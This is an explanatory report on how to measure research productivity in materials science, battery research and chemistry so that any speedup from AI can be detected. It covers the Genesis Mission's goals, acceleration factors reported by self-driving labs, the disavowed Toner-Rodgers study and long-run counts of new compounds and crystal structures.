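# Measuring Research Progress in Materials, Batteries and Chemistry to Detect Acceleration by AI

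## What research productivity means and why a baseline is needed

Materials science, battery research and chemistry supply much of the physical technology in daily use, from the cells in electric cars to the catalysts used to make fertilizer. People can measure, at least roughly, how fast these technologies improve. Governments and forecasters now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up that improvement by factors of two to well above ten. Checking whether it does requires a baseline of how fast progress was, and how much its pace normally varied, before AI could have changed it.

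One of these expectations is official US policy. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a program to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models and apply it to a list of national research problems. The Department of Energy (DOE) leads the mission, which it says would "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" (*Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025).

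### What the Genesis Mission has promised to double

That announcement gives neither a unit of productivity nor a starting value. The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), does not mention doubling. It requires yearly reports to the president, the first due in November 2026, on topics that include "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies".

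Officials have since restated the goal in ways that are not equivalent. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, described the goal in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) as doubling the productivity and impact of spending on science research and development (R&D), which would make dollars the denominator. In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, Gil applied the goal to the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", whereas DOE's own Office of Science has an annual budget of roughly $8 billion. In a letter that opens the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission University/Science Philanthropy Summit* (2026), Gil paired the doubling with cutting the time to critical discoveries "from years to months", which, read literally, is closer to a factor of twelve than a factor of two.

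DOE has named some yardsticks, but most of them don't measure research productivity. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Gil listed four at a House hearing in December 2025: AI computing capacity, the size and AI-readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and whether scientists adopt them. A laboratory could double all four and discover no more than before. The first-year results that open the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) also measure activity: 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners, and a list of challenges that has grown from 26 to 33. In at least one exception, the nuclear energy entry in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* promises schedules at least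 twice as fast and operating costs more than 50% lower. Anyone with a record of how long reactors take today could check whether schedules speed up that much.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, asked for more targets of that kind in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026). It wanted DOE to choose fewer than 26 priorities and attach to each an outcome that Congress could verify, arguing that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26." DOE would have to say, for example, how much cheaper electricity should become or how new materials would change the lives of ordinary Americans. IFP supports the mission and wants Congress to fund it once DOE has answered such questions. In *The Genesis Mission*, Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges of the Center for Strategic and International Studies are confident that AI will accelerate discovery, but they too list how to define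 and track research output as an open question.

The Department of Energy asked outsiders about this at its February 2026 summit, where research productivity was one of five topics. More than 400 people from universities and science philanthropies attended. According to the department's summary, which records participants' views and not its own policy, they dismissed counts of papers and citations as late and poor proxies. They preferred to measure "impact", by which they meant validated models, technology that reaches practical use, progress on the national challenges, and a shorter wait between discovery and impact. They put that wait at about 20 years today, so a ten-year target would end before much of the benefit from a discovery in 2026 arrived. Some also called for "fuzzy" metrics that researchers would find harder to game, but nobody could show that a goal with such metrics had failed.

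### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological development in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive labor of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. They therefore expect total research effort to rise sharply once AI's contribution rivals that of humans.

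More effort does not buy progress in proportion, and their model allows for this in two ways. It takes the yearly growth rate of technology to be

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is research effort, A is the level technology has already reached, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another: a hundredfold rise in effort speeds research up only about thirtyfold. They set β at 2.4, because the easy discoveries come first and each further gain costs more. For technology to grow ten times faster, effort must first jump about 21.5-fold (21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10). It must then grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, just to keep up with the rising difficulty. Ten years at 40% multiplies effort by another 29 or so, which brings the total to roughly 620-fold. In their conservative scenario AI research effort grows ten-million-fold over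 the decade after it matches the human total, and the model then yields more than 300 years of progress.

The weak point is the assumption that thinking can replace everything else in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that experiments take time, that some must run one after another, and that laboratories need equipment. They answer that abundant AI labor would design far better experiments, extract more from existing data and replace some tests with simulation, and that high returns would attract investment in more laboratories and robots. In a footnote, they also try a more pessimistic model, in which extra effort is limited by tasks that cannot be done in parallel. In that model, the ten-million-fold increase raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. This still exceeds the tenfold threshold, but the model omits the rising difficulty of discovery, and they grant that the case "no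 longer seems clear" once it is included.

The forecast is also about average progress across all fields, so it could come true even if batteries kept improving at their old rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects could deliver the century of progress even if medicine stood still. But they name materials science among the fields where good simulations could often replace physical experiments, and data on materials can test that narrower claim.

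Both claims can be expressed as a speedup, which is the new pace of progress divided by the baseline pace. A century of progress in a decade is an average speedup of ten, and the conservative scenario implies thirty or more. The Genesis goal of doubling productivity implies a speedup of two if research effort stays level, but only once the doubling is complete. If the speedup rises from one to two at a constant percentage rate over ten years, it averages 1.44, so the decade would bring about 14 years of progress at the old pace. If "multi-fold" means about three times or more, the Genesis Mission could fully meet its goal without ever producing a multi-fold speedup.

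### Pace, productivity and the part that AI caused

The conversion needed an assumption about research effort because pace and productivity are different quantities. The pace of progress is how fast a technology improves, such as the yearly percentage gain in the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Research productivity is that improvement rate divided by the research effort behind it. A third quantity is the part of the pace or productivity that exists only because researchers had AI.

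An invented battery field shows how far apart the three can drift.

| Year | Researchers | Improvement per year | Improvement per 1,000 researchers | Improvement there would have been without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,000 | 4% | 4 points | 4% |
| 2030 | 3,000 | 6% | 2 points | 5% |
| 2035 | 1,000 | 3% | 3 points | 2% |

In a hypothetical field, investment triples the number of researchers between 2020 and 2030. The pace of progress rises by only half, so productivity per researcher falls by half. AI raises the pace in 2030 from 5% to 6%, a gain of a fifth. Investors then withdraw, and by 2035 the pace is below its 2020 level. Productivity has partly recovered, however, and AI now raises the pace from 2% to 3%, a gain of half. Someone who tracked only the pace would conclude that AI had stopped helping when its proportional effect was largest.

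Nobody can observe the values in the last column, so analysts have to estimate them from how the field behaved before AI. This is the main reason to record a baseline early, while there are still years that AI has not affected.

A baseline is also not necessarily flat. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technological progress kept a roughly constant pace. Progress per researcher therefore fell by about 3.3% a year. If that decline continued for another decade without help from AI, productivity in 2035 would be about 72% of its 2025 level. "Doubling" productivity could then mean reaching twice the 2025 level, which is 2.8 times the trend level for 2035, or twice the trend level, which is only 1.4 times the 2025 level. The first target is about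 40% higher than the second.

### From a predicted candidate to a price

A battery cell is the basic unit that stores energy in chemical form and releases it as electric current. An electric car's battery contains hundreds or thousands of cells. Each cell has two electrodes, an anode and a cathode, separated by an electrolyte. When a lithium-ion cell delivers current, lithium ions (charged atoms) move through the electrolyte from the anode, usually graphite, to the cathode, usually a compound of lithium with metals such as nickel or iron. The electrolyte, most often a liquid, blocks electrons, so they travel through an external circuit, such as a motor or phone. The cathode accounts for much of a cell's cost and determines much of its capacity, so many searches for new battery materials are for cathodes. Others are for solid electrolytes that would not catch fire.

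A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed. Iron catalysts, for example, make it practical to turn nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia for fertilizer. Chemists judge a catalyst by how fast the reaction runs, how much of the output is the product they want, and how long it lasts.

A new cathode material passes through several stages before it reaches a car. Software or a chemist predicts a compound that should be stable and hold a lot of lithium. Someone then synthesizes a sample, often a few grams of powder, to find out whether the compound exists and behaves as predicted. If a cell made with it beats earlier ones, and an independent laboratory confirms the measurement, the result is a verified record. The team writes a paper or files a patent, though companies often file well before any outsider tests the material. Years later a manufacturer may sell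 a product that contains the material, and if the factory runs well, the price per unit of stored energy falls.

Each of these stages produces something that can be counted, but a speedup at one stage need not speed up the next. At the December 2025 hearing Gil spoke of "accelerations of 100x, 1,000x, 10,000x" from AI models over traditional systems, as Zhang reported, while Gil's own mission aims at a doubling. These figures are compatible because a large speedup in one step can have little effect on the total time. If predicting candidates takes a tenth of the time from idea to product, making that step 100 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.11, and making it 10,000 times faster barely changes that factor. This calculation slightly understates the benefit of AI, since better predictions also mean fewer failed syntheses later. But participants at the Department of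 Energy summit, asked what would limit research if AI worked perfectly, named experiments and the fabrication of materials alongside human judgment.

### Delay, noise, coverage and the cost of faking

No count along this chain is good enough on its own, and four tests can be used to compare them. One is delay, the time between a change in research and a change in the measure. Counts of predicted candidates respond within days, while prices may take a decade or more to reflect a discovery.

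Noise is the ordinary variation from year to year. If a measure grows by 4% a year on average but by between 0% and 10% in any given year, a single year of 8% growth is within the normal range, and only a long run of such years would be evidence of acceleration.

Coverage is the share of the field, and of the chain, that a measure includes. It matters for the Genesis Mission because, as Girishankar and Borges note, the executive order relies on redeploying existing resources rather than on new money, and they expect some research programs to lose resources. Gil has disputed reports that money is being diverted, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). If money were being diverted, output would rise in the favored fields and fall elsewhere, and a measure that covered only the favored fields would show a speedup that had not occurred in American science as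 a whole.

The cost of faking is what someone would have to spend to improve a measure without making any progress. Gil's first yardstick, computing capacity, does well on delay and noise, but anyone with enough money can raise it by buying machines. Papers cost even less now that AI can draft them, and summit participants worried about a flood of what they called "AI slop". A false performance record has to hold up when another laboratory measures it. To fake a lower battery price, a company would have to keep selling real batteries at a loss.

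## Speed gains measured inside laboratories

Researchers can look for a speedup most quickly in a single laboratory, by counting how many experiments they need to reach a goal with and without AI. Most such tests come from self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. The software typically needs about one-sixth as many experiments. That would count as a multi-fold speedup, but the comparison is usually with choosing experiments at random, which is not how chemists worked before AI.

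### How software chooses the next experiment

Most self-driving laboratories use a version of a method called Bayesian optimization. Suppose a team wants a battery electrolyte that conducts ions as well as possible. The team decides which variables to change, such as the proportions of three ingredients, and sets limits for each. A robot makes and measures a few starting recipes. From these results, a statistical model predicts the conductivity of every untried recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule combines each prediction and its uncertainty into a score. The robot then makes and measures the recipe with the highest score, the model updates its predictions with the result, and the cycle repeats.

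The rule has to weigh promising recipes against unexplored ones, because a laboratory that always tests the best prediction may never look where something better lies. One common rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. Say recipe A has a predicted conductivity of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and recipe B has 8 with an uncertainty of 4. A rule that adds the full uncertainty scores them at 11 and 12 and picks B, the less explored one. If the rule adds only half, the scores are 10.5 and 10, and it picks A. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a fuller rule, which picks the experiment with the highest value of

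expected value of the result + η × information gained − λ × cost − κ × risk

where η, λ and κ set how much information, expense and danger count.

Language models increasingly connect this loop to a laboratory's software and protocols, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The models reduce the programming a laboratory needs, but a wrong command to a robot can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

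A self-driving laboratory can save time because its robots run more experiments per day and its software needs fewer of them. According to *Infrastructure First* (2026), a person runs a few experiments per day, and in organic synthesis rarely more than about ten reactions. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) describes an automated system that took about 100 measurements an hour and could have taken 1,200 if the reactions had been faster. The standard measures of acceleration leave out this faster pace and count only the reduction in the number of experiments needed.

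### The acceleration factor and the enhancement factor

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, review both standard measures. The acceleration factor (AF) is how many times fewer experiments a method needs than a reference method to reach the same result:

AF = n(reference) / n(AI)

where n is the number of experiments each method needs to reach a chosen target. The enhancement factor (EF) instead fixes the number of experiments and compares the best results so far:

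EF = best result with AI / best result with the reference

If random search needs 120 experiments to find an electrolyte with a conductivity of 9, and the software needs 20, the acceleration factor (AF) is 120 / 20, or 6. If random search has reached a conductivity of only 7.5 after 20 experiments, the enhancement factor (EF) at that point is 9 / 7.5, or 1.2.

The two can differ this much because random search finds decent results quickly but excellent ones slowly. After n random experiments, the median best result beats a fraction q of all possible results, where q^n = 1/2. Random search therefore needs 69 experiments for an even chance of reaching the top 1%, and 693 for the top 0.1%. If the software reaches those levels after 20 and 35 experiments in a single run, its AF is 3.5 at the first target and 20 at the second. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the AF kept rising until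 the software found the best possible result.

The EF cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the median one. If the median electrolyte has a conductivity of 5 and the best possible one has 10, no method can score above 2. The EF also depends on where the measurement scale puts zero. Raising a material's maximum working temperature from 10 °C to 20 °C gives an EF of 2 in degrees Celsius but only 1.04 in kelvins.

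### What the published factors show

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, of which only 40% had measured performance against any reference. From those they extracted 33 acceleration factors. The median was 6 and the range ran from 1.3 to 100. Sorting their 33 cases by reference method gives very different medians:

| Reference method | Cases | Median AF | Range |
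|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread experiments (a grid or similar) | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
| Human researchers | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row matters most for a baseline because AI would replace human choice, but it has only two cases. In one, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, and the software needed ten. The software had little room to do better because temperature was the only variable to adjust. In the other case, on battery electrolytes, the table lists random search as 1.3 times faster than the human reference and Bayesian optimization as six times faster than random search, which together would make the software about eight times faster than people.

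A larger contest compared Bayesian optimization with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables, using results a laboratory had already recorded. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the software's average overtook theirs by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments the software found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. This is good evidence that software can choose better than experts in a large, well-defined search. It doesn't give an AF for the best conditions, because the chemists never reached them.

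Most of the 33 cases involved no new experiments. In 19, researchers replayed the search on stored measurements, and in seven they used a simulation. Only seven compared two sets of physical experiments. These physical comparisons have a higher median, 18, but three concern the toughness of the same kind of structure, so they are weak evidence that gains are larger in real laboratories than in replays.

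Adesiji and colleagues also report that the AF tends to rise with the number of variables, because random search becomes less effective faster than software-guided search as the space grows. Their own cases only partly support this, since the median AF rises from 2.5 for one to three variables to 10 for four, then falls to 7.4 for five to ten. In a separate sample of 17 studies, Volk and Abolhasani found no clear relation between the number of variables and the number of trials a laboratory took to reach its best result. Searches with more variables should take more trials, so they inferred that many laboratories had stopped before finding the true optimum.

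Enhancement factors (EFs) are much smaller than acceleration factors (AFs). When researchers compared the best property value found, the EF was always between 1 and 2. It typically peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then fell as random search caught up. Some studies report EFs as high as 23, but they use the term for a different measure, based on how many good materials each method found. AF and EF can differ widely in the same study. Software designing tough structures needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid search, but its EF never exceeded about 1.2. A yearly record of the toughest structure would show a gain closer to 1.2 times than 18 times.

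### How to inflate an acceleration factor

The easiest way to report a large speedup is to choose a slow reference. In the Chinese news report *科学家，有了“新同事”*, Bao and Liu (2026) describe a robot chemist at the University of Science and Technology of China that searched 3.76 million possible recipes for a catalyst to make oxygen on Mars. The search took six weeks, where people would supposedly have needed 2,000 years, a speedup of about 17,000. But the 2,000 years assume that people would test every recipe, at about five a day. At its stated 2,000 operations a day, the robot itself could have tested at most about 2% of the recipes. Bao and Liu equate its daily work to that of five or six researchers. One chemist testing five random recipes a day would have an even chance of finding one in the top 0.1% within about 20 weeks. The robot's recipe may be better than that, but almost all of the factor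 of 17,000 comes from the choice of reference.

Random search can also be too weak a baseline. *Post-ageing guided closed-loop discovery of multi-element alloy catalysts for automotive exhaust purification* reports that discovery became 20 to 30 times more efficient. On three measures of performance, 27.0%, 44.3% and 37.2% of the alloys chosen by the model beat a palladium catalyst by a set margin, compared with 1.3%, 3.1% and 1.5% of randomly chosen alloys. The ratios are 21, 14 and 25, so the reported range is generous. A specialist in exhaust catalysts would presumably also do better than random choice, but the comparison does not include one.

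A team can also pick the target after seeing the results. For the tough structures, the AF is 18 if the target is the best design in the grid, and 56 if it is the best design the software found within its time budget. Both figures are correct, so the team could use either in a press release. Teams could prevent this by fixing the target in advance, or by publishing the best result after every experiment so that readers could calculate the AF for any target.

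Tests on problems with known answers make the search look easier than it was. The highest AF in the review, 100, comes from a search for better palladium films in which the software matched 10,000 random samples after 100 steps. The samples were simulated with a computer model that the researchers had fitted to real measurements. In any such test, someone has already worked out which variables matter and what ranges to search, which may be most of the work in a new problem. Adesiji and colleagues note that even physical tests often leave out the experiments used to set these limits. If the software in the earlier example needed 60 such experiments before its 20, and random search needed none, its AF would fall from 6 to 1.5.

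The speed gain also depends on the goal of the search. Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, tested three kinds of model on four sets of catalysts. Searches guided by these models were up to 20 times faster than random search at finding all the good catalysts. They were hardly faster at finding a single good catalyst, because the models needed 10 to 100 samples to train on and random search often found one within that many. They were generally no faster at producing a model that predicts how all the catalysts behave, a goal closer to basic research.

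The definition of the acceleration factor (AF) also varies. *Agents for sequential learning using multiple-fidelity data* calculates it as a difference in the number of experiments instead of a ratio. If the reference needs 120 experiments and the software needs 20, the difference is 100 and the ratio is 6.

Volk and Abolhasani, both then at North Carolina State University, proposed that every self-driving laboratory report seven things:

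- how much human help it needs,
- how long it can run, with and without assistance,
- how many experiments it completes per hour, in practice and in theory,
- how much repeated measurements of the same sample recipe vary,
- how much material each experiment uses,
- which variables it can change, and over what range,
- how efficiently it finds good results, compared with random search and the best existing methods.

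The 17 studies in their sample fell well short of this. About 65% did not compare algorithms, and 71% gave no data on precision, though noisy measurements can slow a search so much that a faster robot cannot compensate. None quantified the range of experiments the laboratory could perform. Abolhasani also complained, in NC State's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?*, that research teams define "autonomous" differently.

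*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes AI agents that plan and run optimization campaigns, and its benchmarks compare the system with versions of itself that lack certain parts. This shows which parts help, but not how much faster the whole system is than a chemist. Researchers can multiply acceleration factors measured at the same target, so a laboratory could compare each new method with an older one and work back to a comparison with people. Without these comparisons, a factor of two in 2026 could mean a larger or smaller gain over people than a factor of ten in 2020.

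### The Toner-Rodgers paper

Reducing the number of experiments may not give a company more useful materials if its staff spend most of their time on other work. In the abstract of a talk, *Accelerating energy materials discovery in practice*, Linda Hung of the Toyota Research Institute wrote that it is often unclear whether AI and automation speed up materials development in industry. A paper from late 2024 seemed to settle the question.

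In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed to have studied 1,018 scientists in the research laboratory of a large, unnamed US company. MIT has since disavowed the paper, so its figures are not evidence of AI's effects. He wrote that the company had introduced, in three waves from May 2022, an AI tool that proposed new compounds, and that it had assigned teams to the waves at random. Comparing teams that had the tool with teams still waiting for it would then have isolated its effect.

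The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes, and that research efficiency rose by 13–15% after costs. It also claimed that the output of the top tenth of scientists rose by 81% while the bottom third gained little, and that 82% of scientists became less satisfied with their work.

Economists had wanted this kind of study. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered it, according to Futurism, and Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel Prize in economics, called it "fantastic". His MIT colleague David Autor told the Journal he was "floored", according to *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. Toner-Rodgers submitted the paper to The Quarterly Journal of Economics, a leading journal.

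According to the same article, the Journal later reported that a computer scientist with experience in materials science had approached Acemoglu and Autor. The two economists took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On May 16, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint server arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not followed its instruction to request this himself, and it said that he had left the university. MIT declined to disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy law. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

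Experts had discussed the results for about six months without being able to check them. The paper did not name the company, so nobody could look up its patents. No public series counted the materials that industrial laboratories discover each year, so nobody could say whether the claimed 44% rise was unusual. The claim was modest enough to believe, and it fitted what many readers already expected. An independent baseline would have given readers something besides their expectations to compare it with, though it would not have proved the paper wrong.

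### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No published trial appears to have randomly given working chemists or materials scientists access to AI and then counted their discoveries. The recent evidence consists of demonstrations without a comparison group, surveys, and trials that measured something else.

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes the best-documented demonstration. OpenAI connected its model GPT-5.4 to an automated laboratory run by Molecule.one. The model suggested adding TEMPO, a mild oxidant, to a usually low-yielding reaction that joins two kinds of molecule common in drug research. In three months the laboratory ran 10,080 reactions, and the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated 14 combinations by hand, 11 gave higher yields than before. Human chemists had selected the idea for testing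 and corrected parts of the plan.

The result is a real improvement in a useful reaction, but the speedup is unknown because no team of chemists tried to improve the same reaction without the model. OpenAI compares the number of reactions with the pace of a chemist who runs three a day, which comes to about 13 years of work at 250 working days a year. At ten a day, the upper end of the human pace in *Infrastructure First*, the same number would take four years. A chemist might also have tested the ten oxidants in far fewer reactions.

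Some claims rest on a single success. Sun (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, reports that a group at Duke University grew a two-dimensional semiconductor on the first attempt using settings chosen by AI. Students had expected this to take months of trial and error. One success cannot show how often the AI would succeed or how long the students would have taken.

Surveys cover more people but rely on self-reports. In Codreanu, Imas and colleagues' *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, more than 600 scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Doing 40 hours of work in 33 is a speedup of about 1.2 times. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI outputs. About 44% of the scientists said their main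 bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. In their survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is a prediction rather than a measurement.

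Randomized trials of AI in science are feasible on a large scale. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covered 31,020 preprints from 150 fields. In the summer of 2024, the researchers chose half of the preprints at random and emailed their authors AI feedback. Over the next month, those authors posted 12.55% more revised versions than the others. Revisions were so rare without the feedback that this amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers, and a revision is much less significant than a discovery. But a similar design could work in laboratories if companies or funders assigned access to AI tools at random and counted verified results.

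### Why benchmark scores do not measure output

AI developers also test models on questions about materials research. They may take a problem from a published battery paper, such as a cathode that loses capacity, ask the model how to fix it, and grade the answer for plausibility, novelty and a convincing mechanism. A high score shows that the model can propose sensible ideas, but not that a laboratory with the model solves more problems, because nobody makes or tests the proposed material.

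A model can beat experts on a test without producing a measurable gain in finished laboratory work. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI. That summer, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Novices with AI did tend to get further through the individual steps. The participants were beginners and the models are now more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence of what today's models do for professional chemists.

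Better answers could still raise output in chemistry when laboratories have more hypotheses than they can test. If a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a year and five succeed, a model that doubles the success rate would double its output, but one that supplies ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality would only add to the backlog. Models should therefore be scored on how often their ideas succeed in physical tests, compared with ideas that chemists choose themselves. In OpenAI's project, experiments supported three of the four proposals that its chemists selected and disproved the fourth. Four proposals are too few to estimate a success rate, and the project did not test a matching set of the chemists' own ideas.

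## Counts of new compounds and predicted materials

If AI helps chemists find good materials in fewer experiments, the number of new compounds they report each year should rise. These reports go back to 1800, which gives this measure the longest baseline in chemistry. But the count can also grow because a database changed its rules or software listed crystals that nobody has made.

### Two centuries of new substances

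In 2019 Eugenio Llanos, Guillermo Restrepo and colleagues published a count of the new substances in Reaxys, a database of chemical reactions owned by the publisher Elsevier. They covered substances that academic journals had reported in single-step reactions between 1800 and 2015. The yearly number grew by about 4.4% a year, as the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences announced in *To the Very Core of Chemistry* (2019). Restrepo (2022), in *Chemical space*, gives an equation for the trend:

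s(t) = 51.85 × e^(0.04324 × (t − 1800))

where s(t) is the number of new substances in year t. On this curve chemists reported about 52 new substances in 1800 and 565,000 in 2015. Output doubles every 16 years and triples every 25. If chemists in 2040 report three times as many new substances as in 2015, they will only have kept to the old trend. A multi-fold speedup would mean about three times the number that the curve gives for the same year.

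Output in a typical year was within a factor of about 1.4 of the curve, and most of the variation came early in the record. Year-to-year variation fell sharply around 1860 and again around 1980, which divides the record into three periods. Restrepo suggests that output was erratic before 1860 because there were so few chemists that a setback in one research group could affect the world total. Around 1860 chemists worked out how atoms connect within molecules, which let them plan new compounds more systematically. Nobody has established what caused the change around 1980, though Restrepo mentions computers and better instruments as possible causes. Yearly output has varied least since then, which should make a recent speedup easier to see.

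The world wars caused the two large dips in the record. The first returned yearly output to its level of 37 years earlier, and the second to its level of 16 years earlier, which on the fitted curve would be falls of roughly 80% and 50%. Output returned to the old curve after each war, so it must have grown very fast during the recovery years for reasons other than better methods. Anyone measuring from 1918 or 1945 would have found a large speedup.

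The steady growth in new compounds makes a convenient baseline, but it also raises doubt about whether the count would detect an acceleration by AI. Chemistry World's *Chemistry is well suited to quantitative studies of its history* remarks that it is almost as if advances in theory and technique made no difference to how productively chemists make new substances. If quantum mechanics did not change the growth rate, AI might not either, even if it greatly improved the choice of what to make. The count also omits the results that companies keep to themselves, which the historian Jeffrey Johnson calls a "private chemical space".

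Restrepo cites a 1997 study by Joachim Schummer, who went through the indexes of printed handbooks by hand and found that the total number of known substances grew 5.5% a year. Bartosz Grzybowski and colleagues counted only organic compounds and found growth of 8.3% a year before 1900 and 4.4% afterwards. Restrepo says this is because their count left out inorganic chemistry, which contributed much of the early output. A young field can grow very fast from a small base, so the 4.4% for all of chemistry would be a poor baseline for, say, solid battery electrolytes.

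### What the databases count as new

CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, runs the largest registry of chemicals and has assigned a number to every substance it registers since 1965. It registered its 50 millionth substance in 2009 and its 100 millionth in 2015, and by March 2025 it had 219 million, according to Sciencebase's *100 million chemicals*. The total therefore grew by about 12% a year from 2009 to 2015 and 8% a year from 2015 to 2025, well above the rate in Reaxys.

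A substance can enter the registry without anyone having made it. CAS requires that a substance be "characterized by physical methods or described in a patent document example or claim", according to a CAS (2025) fact sheet. Patents often list molecules that the inventors have only drawn. CAS calls these "prophetic" substances and gives them registry numbers, and since January 2009 it has collected them from all nine major patent offices. If a patent lists a million or more, CAS covers them with general formulas instead of individual numbers. A company could still use AI to fill a patent with several hundred thousand structures, which would raise the registry's count accordingly.

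Even the published totals are easy to misread. The 2025 fact sheet gives "more than 294 million" substances and 75.4 million protein and DNA sequences. The 294 million appears to include the sequences, because subtracting them leaves 219 million, which is close to the 204 million substances listed on an older CAS page that counts sequences separately. Comparing 204 million with 294 million would give growth of 44%, but without the sequences it is about 7%.

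The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) is closer to materials science. It records where the atoms sit in crystals such as minerals, metals and battery cathodes. In March 2016 it had 181,000 entries and was adding 6,000 a year, according to the University of Tokyo's *ICSD*. By February 2025 it was adding over 16,000 a year, according to *New ICSD Scientific Manual 2025* (2025) from its publisher, FIZ Karlsruhe. That looks like a 2.7-fold speedup during the same years that AI came into use in the field.

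FIZ Karlsruhe's *About ICSD* explains that the publisher widened the database's definition to include calculated structures in 2017 and some metal-organic ones in 2018. Of the 327,833 entries in October 2025, 35,221 were calculated and 51,460 were metal-organic. Excluding these two groups leaves about 241,000 entries, 60,000 more than in March 2016. Under the old definition, then, the database grew by roughly 6,300 entries a year, almost exactly its earlier pace.

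The Cambridge Structural Database (CSD), maintained by the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), covers crystals of organic and metal-organic compounds. CCDC's *CSD Publication Year Statistics* (2026) shows that the number of structures published each year grew from 656 in 1965, the earliest year listed, to 20,098 in 2000 and 59,633 in 2017. Growth then stopped, and from 2018 to 2024 the yearly number stayed between 58,000 and 65,000, never changing by more than 5% from one year to the next.

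Analysts could detect a doubling almost at once in a series with this little year-to-year noise, but only if they agreed on the baseline. For example, 120,000 structures published in 2030 would be about twice the level of recent years, but fewer than the 137,000 that crystallographers would have published if output had kept growing at its 2000–2017 rate of 6.6% a year.

The CSD also counts structures rather than compounds. It includes different crystal forms of one compound, and even the same form measured at another temperature, because each adds useful data, according to CCDC's *Countdown to 1 Million Crystal Structures*. CCDC's *CSD Entries* (2026) reports that the database held 1,431,347 structures but only 1,274,034 different compounds at the start of 2026.

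### How a computer decides that a material is stable

The most striking recent counts come from software that predicts which crystals could exist. The software starts from a compound's formation energy, which is its energy per atom relative to its pure elements. A compound with a negative formation energy will not tend to break down into its elements. It may still break down into other compounds, so the software also has to compare it with every known alternative.

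Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and the software proposes a new compound, A₃B. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A. Half the atoms would then be in AB, so the mixture would average −0.5 eV per atom. If A₃B has a formation energy of −0.4 eV per atom, it is more stable than the pure elements but less stable than the mixture. At −0.6 eV per atom, it is more stable than both.

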